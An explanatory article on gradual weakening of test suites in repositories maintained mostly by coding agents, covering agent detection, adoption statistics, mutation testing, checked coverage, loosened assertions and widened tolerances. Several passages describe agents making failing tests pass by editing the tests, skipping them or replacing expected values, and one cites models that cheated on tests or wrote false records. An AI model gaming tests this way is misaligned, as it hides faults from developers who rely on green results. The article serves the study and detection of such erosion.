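# Gradual loss of test-suite strength in repositories maintained mostly by coding agents

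## Tests, assertions and coding agents

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of a larger program and check the results. Developers run it after each change and call it green when every test passes. How far they can trust a green result depends on the suite's strength, meaning how many of the faults that matter it would detect, given what the program is currently required to do. Strength can fall over months, one small edit at a time, while the suite stays green. Human teams have always had this problem, but it takes a somewhat different form in projects where most changes, including changes to the tests, come from coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to edit and run code, often with little supervision.

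### One function and its test

Take a web shop that charges for delivery. Orders of 50 euros or more go free, and below that the customer pays the courier's rate plus 10%. In Python the rule might look like this:

```python
def delivery_fee(basket, courier):
    if basket.total() >= 50:
        return 0
    return round(courier.rate(basket.country) * 1.10, 2)
```

And this is a test for it:

```python
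@pytest.fixture
def small_basket():
    return Basket(country="FR", prices=[12.00, 8.00])

def test_small_order_pays_rate_plus_ten_percent(small_basket):
    courier = Mock()
    courier.rate.return_value = 6.00
    assert delivery_fee(small_basket, courier) == 6.60
```

The last line is an assertion, a statement that must hold for the test to pass. It is the test's oracle, the part that decides whether the test passes or fails. A test without an assertion passes as long as nothing crashes, which is about the weakest oracle a test can have.

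The small basket is a fixture, which is data or state prepared in advance so that several tests can share it. The courier object is a mock, a stand-in for the courier's real price service that lets the test run without a network and get 6.00 every time. But a mock can let a test go stale without anyone editing it. If the real service began quoting in cents, the mock would still return 6.00 and the test would still pass.

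Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run while the tests run. The test above runs two of the three lines in the function's body. A second test, with a 60-euro basket and an expected fee of 0, would bring coverage to 100%. But coverage counts execution and ignores checking, so someone could delete both assertions and the figure would stay at 100%. Even with the assertions in place, neither test tries an order of exactly 50 euros, so a slip from `>=` to `>` would get past both of them. (Mutation testing plants slips like that one on purpose and counts how many the tests catch.)

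A regression is a fault that a change introduces into behaviour that used to work. A long-lived test suite is mainly for catching regressions. For example, if someone tidies up the function and types 1.01 instead of 1.10, the fee comes out at 6.06 and the test fails.

A repository holds a project's files together with their history. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history, with an author, a date and a message. A pull request proposes to merge one or more commits into the main version, and lets other people read and discuss them first. Continuous integration, or CI, means that a server automatically builds the project and runs its tests whenever someone submits a change. GitHub's service for such jobs ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. A CI server normally runs the tests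 as they stand in the proposed change, so if a pull request edits a test, CI runs the edited version.

### The agent's loop

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that works towards a given goal by running in a loop with access to tools. The tools let it search, read and write files, and run commands. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out each tool call that the model writes and returns the result to it. A typical run on the web shop might go as follows.

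1. The harness sends the model a task, such as "simplify the delivery code and make sure the tests pass", and a list of the available tools.
2. The model asks to read the delivery function and whatever calls it, and the harness returns the text.
3. The model writes an edit. Depending on the settings, the harness either asks the developer for permission or applies the edit at once.
4. The model asks to run the tests, and the output comes back, including any failure messages.
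5. If something failed, the model writes another edit in response and runs the tests again.
6. When the model's reply indicates that the task is complete, the loop ends. Some agents then commit the work or open a pull request.

In the last step, the model uses its own judgement to decide when to stop. Passing tests are usually the best evidence it has, and the task description often asks for them explicitly.

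Suppose the agent has made the 1.01 slip, and the test fails because the fee is 6.06 instead of 6.60. At least three kinds of edit will make the suite pass. The agent can restore 1.10 in the code. It can change the test, either by replacing 6.60 with 6.06 or by checking only that the fee is greater than zero. Or it can change the test configuration, where one line can make the test runner ignore the test file. After any of these edits, the next run reports no failures and the loop can end.

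Editing the test is sometimes the right choice. If the shop has cut its surcharge to 1%, then 6.06 is the correct fee, the old test is out of date, and replacing the number is maintenance. The edit would be identical if it were wrong. Whether it is right depends on the required behaviour, which may be recorded in an issue, mentioned in a conversation or known only to one person, and the agent may not have that information. A human developer facing a failing test has the same options and the same incentive to edit it, but an agent faces the choice many more times, and in the more autonomous settings nobody monitors what it does.

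### Finding the agents' commits

A repository is maintained mostly by agents when agents write the majority of its recent commits, to code and tests alike. Git does not record this anywhere, so researchers have to infer it from the traces that agents leave. A companion paper, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues' *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), catalogues them for dozens of tools. The main ones are:

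- **Bot accounts.** Some agents commit or open pull requests under an account of their own, such as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`.
- **Branch names.** A branch is a parallel line of work inside a repository, and several agents start the names of theirs with a fixed prefix, such as `codex/` or `copilot/`.
- **Co-author lines.** Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, by default adds a line to the commit message that credits Claude as co-author, under the human user's name.
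- **Files.** Many projects keep written instructions for agents in files with standard names, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`.

These traces are fairly trustworthy when they appear. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 commits that their rules had flagged and found 8 clear errors and 19 borderline cases. But agent-written commits can also lack a trace. Horikawa, Li and colleagues point out in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code users can replace the co-author line with any text, and Cursor users can turn theirs off. Some developers let the agent write the code and then commit it by hand. Squash merging, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one, can also remove the markers, and public counts miss private repositories. For these reasons, Amplifying treats every figure in its *Coding Agents Index* (2026), a running tally of agent-signed work on GitHub, as a minimum.

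So far, style is a poor guide to which unsigned commits came from agents. Horikawa and colleagues stripped the signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones. At the actual share of agent commits in the data, about 6%, roughly two out of three commits that the best detector flagged were labelled human. Some of those labels may be wrong, since "human" in the dataset only means that nobody found a signature. The useful signal came mostly from long commit messages and large changes, and much less from the code.

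Indirect evidence also suggests that a substantial share of agents' commits is unsigned. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, compared commits without agent traces in older and newer projects. The median such commit added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. The paper's explanation is that many of these commits are unlabelled agent work, which is probably more likely than people starting to write about three times as much per commit.

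### How common are such repositories?

*Agentic Much?* gives the most careful estimate of adoption. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 active GitHub repositories, each with at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% showed traces of agent use. The lower figure is a count of 15,467 projects with agent files or instructions for Git to ignore such files, plus 12,951 with no such files but with commits or pull requests marked as involving an agent.

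The upper end is an extrapolation. Among the projects with agent files, 61.03% also had marked commits. If commit traces miss the same proportion of agent users among projects without files, the 12,951 represent about 12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220, and the total rises to 28.66%. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold because a project can have an agent's instruction file and hardly use the agent. Robbes and colleagues call the result a very rough approximation.

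Neither number shows that agents write most of the code, because a single instruction file is enough for a project to be counted. Among projects with at least one detected agent commit, only 5.25% used agents for most of their commits since adoption, and 3.09% used them for at least three quarters. These percentages are too low because some agent commits go undetected, but the undercount would have to be enormous for agents to do most of the maintenance in a typical project in that sample.

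The figures are much higher for newer projects. When the group reran the analysis in early April 2026, the range for the older projects had risen to 26.46%–32.89%, while the range for 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 was 71.83%–76.15%. Of the new projects with agent files, 41.2% used agents for more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the proportion among the older ones, and projects where agents contributed to over 80% of commits were no longer rare. Robbes and colleagues warn that their entry requirements may favour agent-heavy projects, because a project only a few months old has to be developed quickly to reach 100 commits.

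More recent figures count pull requests or commits instead of projects, and they vary widely. GitHub reported that agents opened over 40% of pull requests on its site in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Across a million open-source repositories that matter most to other software, the share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026). Horikawa and colleagues' figure of 6% of commits covers June 2025 to August 2026 and includes only repositories that existed before April 2020. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as cited by Amplifying.

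Together, the numbers suggest that agents maintain a large share of new software and a smaller share of old software, and that both shares are growing. An established project usually has a test suite that people built up over years, which can weaken once agents maintain it. In many new projects an agent will have written the original suite, so there may never have been a stronger version to compare it with.

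### Who would notice?

Coding agents are writing tests more often. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.1% of merged pull requests with agent involvement changed test code in 391 Java repositories followed until April 2026. Agents therefore very often write both the code and its tests in the same pull request.

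Human review is the obvious safeguard, but it is limited. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a Rochester Institute of Technology study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers 268 agent pull requests merged in the summer of 2026 in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. No human other than the author had left a review on 56% of them.

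That lone developer sees one pull request at a time, usually with a green tick from CI. The tick shows only that the current tests passed. Neither the tick nor any single pull request shows whether the suite would have caught more six months earlier. If agents write both the code and the tests, how would anyone notice that a green suite now checks less than it used to?

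## What makes one test suite stronger than another

To notice that a test suite has weakened, a maintainer has to compare it with an earlier version. The most readily available measures, test count and line coverage, are little help because neither depends on how much the tests check. It is better to compare which faults in the code would make each version of the suite fail.

A fault is any departure from the program's required behaviour. A suite detects a fault if at least one of its tests passes on a correct program and fails on the faulty one. If the test did not have to pass on a correct program, a test that always fails would count as detecting every fault. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write test suites from a specification, discards such tests before counting the faults that the others detect.

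Test suite A is stronger than test suite B if A detects every fault that B detects and at least one more, counting only faults that matter.

The current requirements determine what counts as a fault. Suppose the web shop stops offering free delivery, and someone deletes the rule and its test. The suite is no weaker, because the faults that test caught can no longer occur. Deleting the test but keeping the rule would weaken the suite.

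Many pairs of suites can't be ranked under this definition, so it gives only a partial order. For example, if the two delivery tests are treated as separate suites, neither is weaker than the other. The small-basket test catches the 1.01 slip but would miss a free-delivery threshold of 500 euros instead of 50. The 60-euro test would catch the wrong threshold but miss the 1.01 slip. Calling either suite better overall means deciding which faults matter more.

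Different kinds of tests in real suites often catch different faults. *Mind the Gap* (Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that planted faults in the code Bitcoin Core uses to verify transactions. The project's default tests caught about 76% of them. Its fuzz tests, which feed the code large numbers of generated inputs, caught just under 12%, including two that the project's functional tests missed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for JavaScript projects, where ordinary tests and snapshot tests (which compare the program's output with a stored copy) tend to catch different types of planted fault.

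After months of commits, a test suite will normally catch some faults that the earlier version missed and miss others that the earlier version caught. Strictly speaking, neither version is then stronger than the other. Checking for erosion, meaning a net fall in strength over many commits, therefore requires examining the gains and losses separately before weighing them against each other.

### Mutation testing

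Nobody can list every fault that a program might have, so D(A) cannot be determined in practice. Mutation testing uses a sample of artificial faults instead.

1. A tool runs the suite on the unchanged program. Every test has to pass, because otherwise a later failure would show nothing.
2. The tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change. These copies are the mutants, and the rules for making them are mutation operators. Stryker, the tool that Fujita and colleagues used, has 16 types of operator. They include changing `+` to `-`, changing `<` to `<=`, replacing a condition with "true" or "false", and emptying a block of code.
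3. The tool runs the tests on each mutant.
4. It sorts the mutants by outcome. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails. It has "survived" if tests ran the changed code and all of them passed, and it has "no coverage" if no test ran that code. A "timeout" means that the tests never finished, for example because the change created an endless loop.

Fujita and colleagues give the two usual formulas for turning these counts into a score:

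```
score over all mutants      = (killed + timeout) / (killed + timeout + survived + no coverage)

score over covered code only = (killed + timeout) / (killed + timeout + survived)
```

Timeouts count as detections in both, which is reasonable because a test run that hangs would alert a developer too.

Ranking test suites by the percentage of all mutants they kill can give a different order from ranking them by the percentage they kill of the mutants they cover. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives a hypothetical example in which suite A covers 50% of a program and kills 80% of the mutants it covers, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly over the code, A kills 40% of all mutants and B kills 42%. B kills more overall because it covers more of the program, even though it kills a smaller share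 of the mutants it covers.

The covered-code score is awkward for tracking a suite over time because it can fall when someone adds a test. Suppose a suite reaches 50 of 100 mutants and kills 40. It scores 40% over all mutants and 80% over covered code. A new test reaches 20 more mutants and kills 5 of them. The score over all mutants rises to 45%, but the covered-code score drops to 64%. Adding a test that passes on the correct program cannot make the suite weaker, since every old test is still there. A drop in the covered-code score is therefore not evidence of erosion by itself, and deleting weak tests can raise the score.

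Some mutants survive because they are not faulty. In an example from Inozemtseva and Holmes, a loop adds one to a counter on each pass, starting from 0, and stops when the counter equals 10. If a mutant changes "equals 10" to "is at least 10", the loop still stops at 10. No test can kill this mutant, because it behaves exactly like the original. Such mutants are called equivalent, and they should be left out of the calculation. But finding them is undecidable in general, as Papadakis, Shin and colleagues point out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), so people have to look for them by hand.

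Many researchers assume that any mutant the full suite misses is equivalent. In the five programs that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied, this assumption classified between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants as equivalent. It is tolerable for comparing parts of a suite, but useless for judging the full suite, which then always scores 100%. Leaving equivalent mutants in does less harm, because they add the same number of survivors to every suite tested on the same mutants and so don't change how the suites rank.

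The larger obstacle is time, since each mutant needs its own run of at least some of the tests. In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) ran part of the test suite for AspectJ, an extension to Java, in 11 seconds, but mutation testing with those tests took about 20 hours. Jain and colleagues needed about 38 days of machine time for 45 Java projects, even with limits of 100 mutants per file and 100 files per project. Developers also spend time reviewing the surviving mutants, often for nothing. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* quantifies this waste and concludes that killing every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable".

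### A price function with six mutants

A shop takes 10% off totals of 100 or more, and then takes 5 off for members:

```python
def price(total, member):
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    if member:
        total = total - 5
    return total
```

Three tests check exact results:

```python
def test_large_order():
    assert price(100, False) == 90

def test_small_order():
    assert price(50, False) == 50

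def test_member():
    assert price(50, True) == 45
```

If we loosen the three assertions but keep the same inputs, all three tests still pass. The first result must now be at most 100, the second must not be null (`None` in Python), and the third must be below 50. The table shows how both versions perform against six handmade mutants.

| Mutant | Exact assertions | Loose assertions |
|---|---|---|
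| `>=` becomes `>` | Killed: 100 instead of 90 | Survives |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Killed: 100 instead of 90 | Survives |
| `*` becomes `/` | Killed: 111.11 instead of 90 | Killed: 111.11 is above 100 |
| `if member` becomes `if not member` | Killed: 85 instead of 90 | Killed: 50 is not below 50 |
| `-` becomes `+` | Killed: 55 instead of 45 | Killed: 55 is not below 50 |
| `return total` becomes `return None` | Killed | Killed |

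The score drops from six out of six (100%) to four out of six (67%). Line coverage stays at 100% because the same inputs run the same lines. The surviving mutants are harmful. The second mutant would give the 10% discount to everyone except the customers who had earned it, and the loose suite would still pass.

The loose suite is weaker here, and this follows from logic alone. Each exact value satisfies the loose assertion that replaced it, so any result that fails a loose assertion also differs from the exact value. As long as the function gives the same answer every time, the exact suite detects every fault that the loose one detects, including faults nobody has thought of. The two surviving mutants show that it also detects faults the loose suite misses. This argument works only because both suites use the same inputs. If the new suite also had a test for a member with a large order, it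 might catch faults that the old one missed, and the two could no longer be ranked this way.

### Checked coverage and the oracle gap

Mutation testing is slow, so it would help to have a measure that is as quick to compute as coverage but also takes assertions into account. Schuler and Zeller proposed checked coverage, the share of a program's statements that influence a result some test checks. Their tool records a run of the tests, then works backwards from each assertion, collecting the statements that supplied a value to the asserted result and the conditions that decided whether those statements ran. The collected statements form a dynamic backward slice.

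One example is a method that returns the larger of two numbers and counts how often it has been called. The method has six relevant statements, and a test with one assertion runs five of them. Four influence the asserted result. The fifth increases the call counter, which no test checks, so checked coverage is four out of six, or 67%.

The difference can be far larger in real projects. In Jaxen, a Java library for querying XML documents, one test ran 83% of the statements in a parser class without checking anything the parser returned. No other test in the main suite used the class, so its checked coverage was 0%, and the parser could have returned wrong results without failing a test.

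But adding one assertion that the parser's result was not null would raise checked coverage to 65%, even though an incorrect result can also be non-null. Schuler and Zeller acknowledge this limit. Checked coverage measures whether a test checks a result, but not how well. In the price example, it is 100% for both suites because every line of the function still feeds into some assertion, so it would not detect the loosening.

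Checked coverage does better when assertions disappear. Schuler and Zeller removed a random 75% of the assertions in seven Java projects. On average, checked coverage fell by 36% and mutation score by 29%. (Their tool also raises false alarms. XStream, a library that saves Java objects as XML, had 94% statement coverage and 28% checked coverage, largely because the tool could not follow the way XStream writes directly to memory.)

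Jain and colleagues combine the two older measures into an "oracle gap", which is coverage minus mutation score for a file or a project. A large positive gap means that the tests run much more code than they check. For the price function, the gap is 0 with the exact assertions and 33 percentage points with the loose ones.

The gap between coverage and mutation score is informative because coverage predicts the score poorly for well-covered files, where prediction matters most. Across the 45 Java projects, files with little coverage nearly always had low scores, since tests cannot kill mutants they never reach, but scores varied widely among well-covered files. When Jain and colleagues counted only mutants in covered code, coverage explained about 2% of the variation in the score.

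High coverage combined with a low mutation score is a decent indicator that a file deserves attention. In a manual review of the 26 files with more than 80% coverage and a mutation score below 20%, the tests for at least 12 clearly lacked several assertions, and the tests for another 7 lacked one particular kind of assertion. The other 7 files were false alarms, caused for instance by mutants that changed only the wording of log messages.

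The gap is less suitable for measuring change, because it can widen when a suite gets stronger. In the database library lmdbjava, a commit added a test for a previously untested method. Coverage of the file rose from 88.6% to 99.6%, and the mutation score from 41.1% to 47.9%. But the gap calculated over covered code widened from 47.5 to 51.6 points, because the new test tried only the case in which nothing goes wrong.

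### Mutants and real faults

Everything so far treats mutants as stand-ins for the faults that people and agents really introduce. Researchers have argued about that assumption for decades.

The best-known case against coverage relies on mutation testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs and compared each suite's coverage with the mutants it killed. The two were closely correlated when suite size was ignored, but larger suites have more of both. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was only low to moderate. For the date library Joda-Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that coverage helps find untested code but is a poor target. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.11,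 but coverage was near 100% in most of its suites and so could hardly vary.

Those results count against coverage only if suites that kill more mutants also tend to find more real faults. The main evidence that they do comes from *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), which examined 357 faults that developers had made and later fixed in five Java programs. The researchers built pairs of suites that differed only by the test that exposes the fault, to see whether that test also detected mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% had no corresponding mutants. Mutant detection also correlated with real-fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did, and the correlation did not depend on coverage.

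Papadakis and colleagues objected that this study had not controlled for suite size. A bigger suite kills more mutants and finds more real faults because it contains more tests. When they compared suites of equal size, on large C and Java programs, the correlation between mutation score and real-fault detection was weak. They attributed much of this to noise from the other mutants, since fewer than 1% behaved like the real faults. However, the suites with the highest scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. A high score is therefore worth having, but a difference of a few points between two middling suites may mean nothing.

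Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a different measure, which estimates how likely a suite that meets a given set of test goals is to catch a particular fault. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the older experiments with over 100,000 tests written by language models and found little evidence that suite size confounded the link between these scores and bug detection. Across 13 model settings, tests from models that killed more mutants also found more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, but the relationship was weak among suites from the same model.

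That last result makes it doubtful that small changes in a score can reveal a gradual loss of strength. But all these studies compared suites with different tests, whereas a maintainer wants to compare two versions of one suite. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) explains that if the mutants and the number of tests stay the same and only the expected results change, suite size cannot account for a difference in kills. The price example is such a comparison, with three tests before and three after.

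Over months of real work, the number of tests changes, usually upwards, so the objection partly applies again. A suite that has doubled in size may have the same mutation score because it kills many more easy mutants but no longer kills a few that resembled real faults. A list of which mutants each version kills is therefore much more useful than the two scores.

Another problem is that tools make mutants from the code as it stands, while strength depends on what the code ought to do. Suppose the price function had multiplied by 0.95 from the start, and someone had copied its output, 95, into the first test as the expected result. The suite would still kill all six mutants, but it would fail on a correct program. In a real example from Zhao and colleagues, a faulty Java method treated the text "abc" as different from the same text stored in another type of object. A model that saw only this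 version wrote a test asserting that the two were different, but when given the corrected version, it wrote one asserting that they were equal.

One remedy is to derive the mutants from the requirements. In TestSuiteBench, a coding agent takes a requirement from the program's specification and edits the program to break that requirement and as little else as possible. Ordinary mutation operators do not guarantee that a mutant breaks any requirement. The benchmark has an average of 74 such agent-made mutants per application, and for 73% of them, exactly one test in the reference suite kills the mutant. The approach needs a detailed written specification, but Egashira and colleagues inspected the documentation of representative projects and found it far too vague for the purpose.

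### What a score can rank

Mutation scores can usually rank two versions of a suite when the program and the mutants are the same, especially if one version kills nearly all the mutants the other kills and clearly more besides. They cannot show how strong either version is on its own. Leith (2026) writes in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* that the kill rate "has no validated absolute scale".

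One reason is that the score depends on which mutants someone chose. Suppose we add three more to the price example, changing 0.9 to 0.8, the member's discount from 5 to 4, and the threshold from 100 to 99. The exact suite kills the first two but misses the third, because it has no test with a total of 99. Its score falls from 100% to 89%. The loose suite misses all three and falls from 67% to 44%. The exact suite is still ahead, but both scores have fallen without any change to the tests. The choice of mutants also affects scores in real code. For one Java file that Jain and colleagues examined, the tests scored 100% when each mutant replaced a whole method with a fixed return value, and 64.2% with ordinary small changes.

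When Schuler and Zeller deleted every assertion from the test suites of their seven projects, the suites still detected 54% of the mutants that the originals had, mostly because the mutants crashed. So a suite with half the mutation score of another may be checking almost nothing.

A suite with a middling score may still catch well over half of the real faults. Leith took tests from Django, a web framework whose tests are mostly written by people, and undid the code change that had arrived with each test. The tests failed in 97.7% of cases. Django's tests had a kill rate of only 48% against small artificial changes to code from the same set of commits.

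A mutation score of 80% means little by itself. If the score falls from 80% to 70% on the same mutants, the suite has stopped detecting at least a tenth of them, and someone can identify which ones.

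## Loosened assertions, widened tolerances and skipped tests

A test suite can stop catching faults when someone edits a failing test until it passes. The edit may loosen an assertion so that it accepts more results, widen the tolerance around an expected number, or keep the test's failure from counting, for example by skipping it. Each of these edits can be legitimate. Line coverage doesn't reveal a looser assertion or a wider tolerance, and it falls after a skip only if no other test runs the same lines.

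### From an exact value to no assertion

The small-basket test for the web shop requires a delivery fee of exactly 6.60. Here is that assertion, followed by weaker and weaker replacements:

```python
fee = delivery_fee(small_basket, courier)

assert fee == 6.60               # exact value
assert 0 < fee < 10              # range
assert isinstance(fee, Number)   # type
assert fee is not None           # not null
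                                 # no assertion
```

Any result that passes one of these checks also passes every check below it, so replacing a check with a lower one may miss more faults but can't catch new ones. The table shows which checks catch each of five faults in the delivery function.

| Fault | Exact value | Range | Type | Not null | No assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 1.01, returns 6.06 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
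| Multiplies by 11, returns 66.00 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Returns the text "6.60" | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Returns nothing | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Crashes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The order of strength depends on the particular checks, not on their category. If the type check required a `float`, the whole number 6 would pass the range check and fail the type check, and neither would be stronger. The amount of strength lost at each step also varies. Replacing the exact value with a range from 6.59 to 6.61 would lose almost nothing.

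The usual good reason to loosen an assertion is that it is stricter than the requirements. A test that compares the full text of an error message fails when someone corrects a typo in it. A test that compares two lists item by item fails when the order changes, even if any order is acceptable. Sometimes the requirement is only that a value falls within a range. For instance, *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* lists a check from the speech-recognition project DeepSpeech that a row number is at least zero and below the number of rows, and likewise for columns.

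An edit can also go too far while responding to a real change in behaviour. Google has an agent called FlowAgent that proposes a repair when a developer's change makes tests fail. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, show some of the proposals that developers looked at and did not apply. In one, a test expected a billing program to have sent two messages:

```java
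assertThat(billSender.getTotalMessages()).isEqualTo(2);       // before
assertThat(billSender.getTotalMessages()).isGreaterThan(2);   // proposed
assertThat(billSender.getTotalMessages()).isEqualTo(3);       // correct
```

The proposed assertion passes when the program sends three or more messages, so it would miss a fault that bills people twice. Another proposal put the check of a bill's total inside a block that catches and ignores billing errors, so an error raised while calculating the total could end the test without failing it.

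These examples show what an agent may propose, not what ends up in a repository, because developers rejected them. Three experienced developers judged 131 of 195 FlowAgent fixes (67%) correct. After the company-wide launch in October 2025, developers previewed a fix on 65,069 changes and applied one on 28,554 of them. Ziftci and colleagues do not report how many of the applied fixes loosened a test. People also often weaken or remove assertions. In an earlier comparison that Milanese and colleagues summarise, human-authored pull requests modified and deleted existing tests more often than agent-supported ones did.

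Repeated loosening can go unnoticed because suites contain overlapping tests. Suppose three tests check the 10% surcharge exactly, for baskets going to France, Spain and Italy. If someone loosens the French test to "greater than zero", the other two still catch the mistake of multiplying by 1.01 instead of 1.10. If someone then loosens the Spanish test, the Italian test still catches it. If someone loosens the Italian test too, no test catches the mistake, even though the third edit looks exactly like the first.

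Nothing prompts anyone to correct an assertion that is too loose, because it keeps passing. One that is too strict will eventually fail on correct code, and someone will have to deal with it.

### Replacing the expected value

Some edits leave the assertion looking as strict as before:

```python
assert fee == 6.60   # before
assert fee == 6.06   # after
```

Neither assertion implies the other, so this change doesn't fit in the order above. If the edit reflects a real cut in the surcharge, the test is as strong as before. Otherwise the new assertion fails on a correct program, so it detects no faults. That is worse than having no assertion, because anyone who restores the correct surcharge gets a failing test.

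Failure messages usually print the actual value next to the expected one, which gives agents an obvious reason to make this edit. FlowAgent is instructed to study those differences and suggest updating the expected values to match. That is often the right repair, because the developer has just changed the behaviour on purpose and the agent can read the description of the change. Several developers told Ziftci and colleagues that they were glad to hand over tedious updates like these.

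When the new value is wrong, the test passes while the fault remains and fails if someone fixes it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls such tests fault-enforcing and examines what can happen to them as a project evolves. A test may keep accepting the fault, later changes may make the test catch it, or the fault may disappear without any test having detected it. A project that merges fault-enforcing tests with successive changes can accumulate several hidden faults.

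Wrong expected values also mislead whoever works on the code next. The function has 1.01 and the test has 6.06, so an agent that reads both to learn the surcharge will find that they agree. Agents do sometimes repair what they inherit. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on the tests or written a false record. The leading models' pass rate fell from 97% to 81%, so they still handled most cases properly. A single wrong number merged months ago is probably harder to spot.

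### What a wider tolerance costs

Some correct programs do not give exactly the same answer every time. Training a machine-learning model usually involves random choices, and arithmetic on a graphics processor can round differently depending on the order of the additions. Tests for such programs accept any result close enough to the expected one, an approach that *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) lists as oracle approximation. The largest difference that a test accepts is its tolerance. Here someone widens it from 0.02 to 0.05:

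```python
accuracy = train_and_score()

assert abs(accuracy - 0.80) <= 0.02   # before
assert abs(accuracy - 0.80) <= 0.05   # after
```

Suppose that the correct program scores 0.80 on average, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 0.01. A fault then lowers the average to 0.77, a shift of 0.03, and leaves the noise as it was. For a tolerance t, the chances that the test fails are:

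```
with the fault (detection)       = P(Z > (t - 0.03) / 0.01)
without the fault (false alarm)  = 2 × P(Z > t / 0.01)
```

Z is a standard normal variable, and the first line omits the tiny chance that a faulty run scores too high to pass. With a tolerance of 0.02, the lowest passing score is 0.78. The average score of faulty runs is one standard deviation below that, so 84% of them fail. With a tolerance of 0.03, the average equals the lowest passing score, so half fail. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average is two standard deviations above the lowest passing score.

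| Tolerance | Chance of detecting the fault | False alarms per run | Chance that at least one of ten such tests fails on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84% | 4.6% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 0.00006% | 0.0006% |

The false alarms in the last column are the legitimate reason for widening a tolerance. If ten independent tests each raise a false alarm in 4.6% of runs, more than a third of all runs fail for no reason, and people soon stop taking failures seriously. Widening the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.03 removes most of these false alarms but substantially reduces detection. Widening it further to 0.05 removes very few more and makes detection about 22 times less likely.

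At a tolerance of 0.05, the faulty program still fails about one run in 44. A test that fails this rarely looks flaky, meaning it can pass and fail on the same version of the code, so the obvious response is to rerun it or widen the tolerance further.

Averaging several runs can solve this problem. The average of nine independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.0033. The test would take nine times as long, but with a tolerance of 0.015 on that average, it would catch the fault more than 99.99% of the time and raise a false alarm less than once in 100,000 tries.

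### How developers choose bounds

*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) identified 79 fixes in 75 bug reports and commits about flaky tests from 20 machine-learning projects. The most common fix, used 15 times, was to adjust a threshold. In one case, developers raised a limit on a model's accuracy under attack from 0.06 to 0.07 because the result occasionally exceeded 0.06. Another 10 fixes removed or disabled the test, and 10 marked it as flaky so that it would rerun after a failure. Those three groups make up 44% of the fixes. Only 9 fixes corrected the program itself, but they show that an intermittent failure can point to a real fault. One of those programs mishandled invalid numbers when computing a loss.

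In 12 cases, developers fixed the random seed, the starting number that determines a program's random choices. The test then gives the same result every time and can check an exact value, but it covers only one sequence of choices and may break when someone changes the order in which the program draws random numbers.

*FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) automates the adjustment of tolerances in flaky tests. It runs a test many times, estimates how extreme the results can get, and sets a bound that correct code should almost always satisfy. One test required a distance below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. The tool proposed 0.2, which should pass 99.9% of the time, and the project's developers accepted the change. This is much better than guessing, but the tool assumes that the current code is correct. If a fault is already causing some of the extreme results, the new bound will allow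 them. FLEX also does not tighten a bound that is looser than its calculation suggests.

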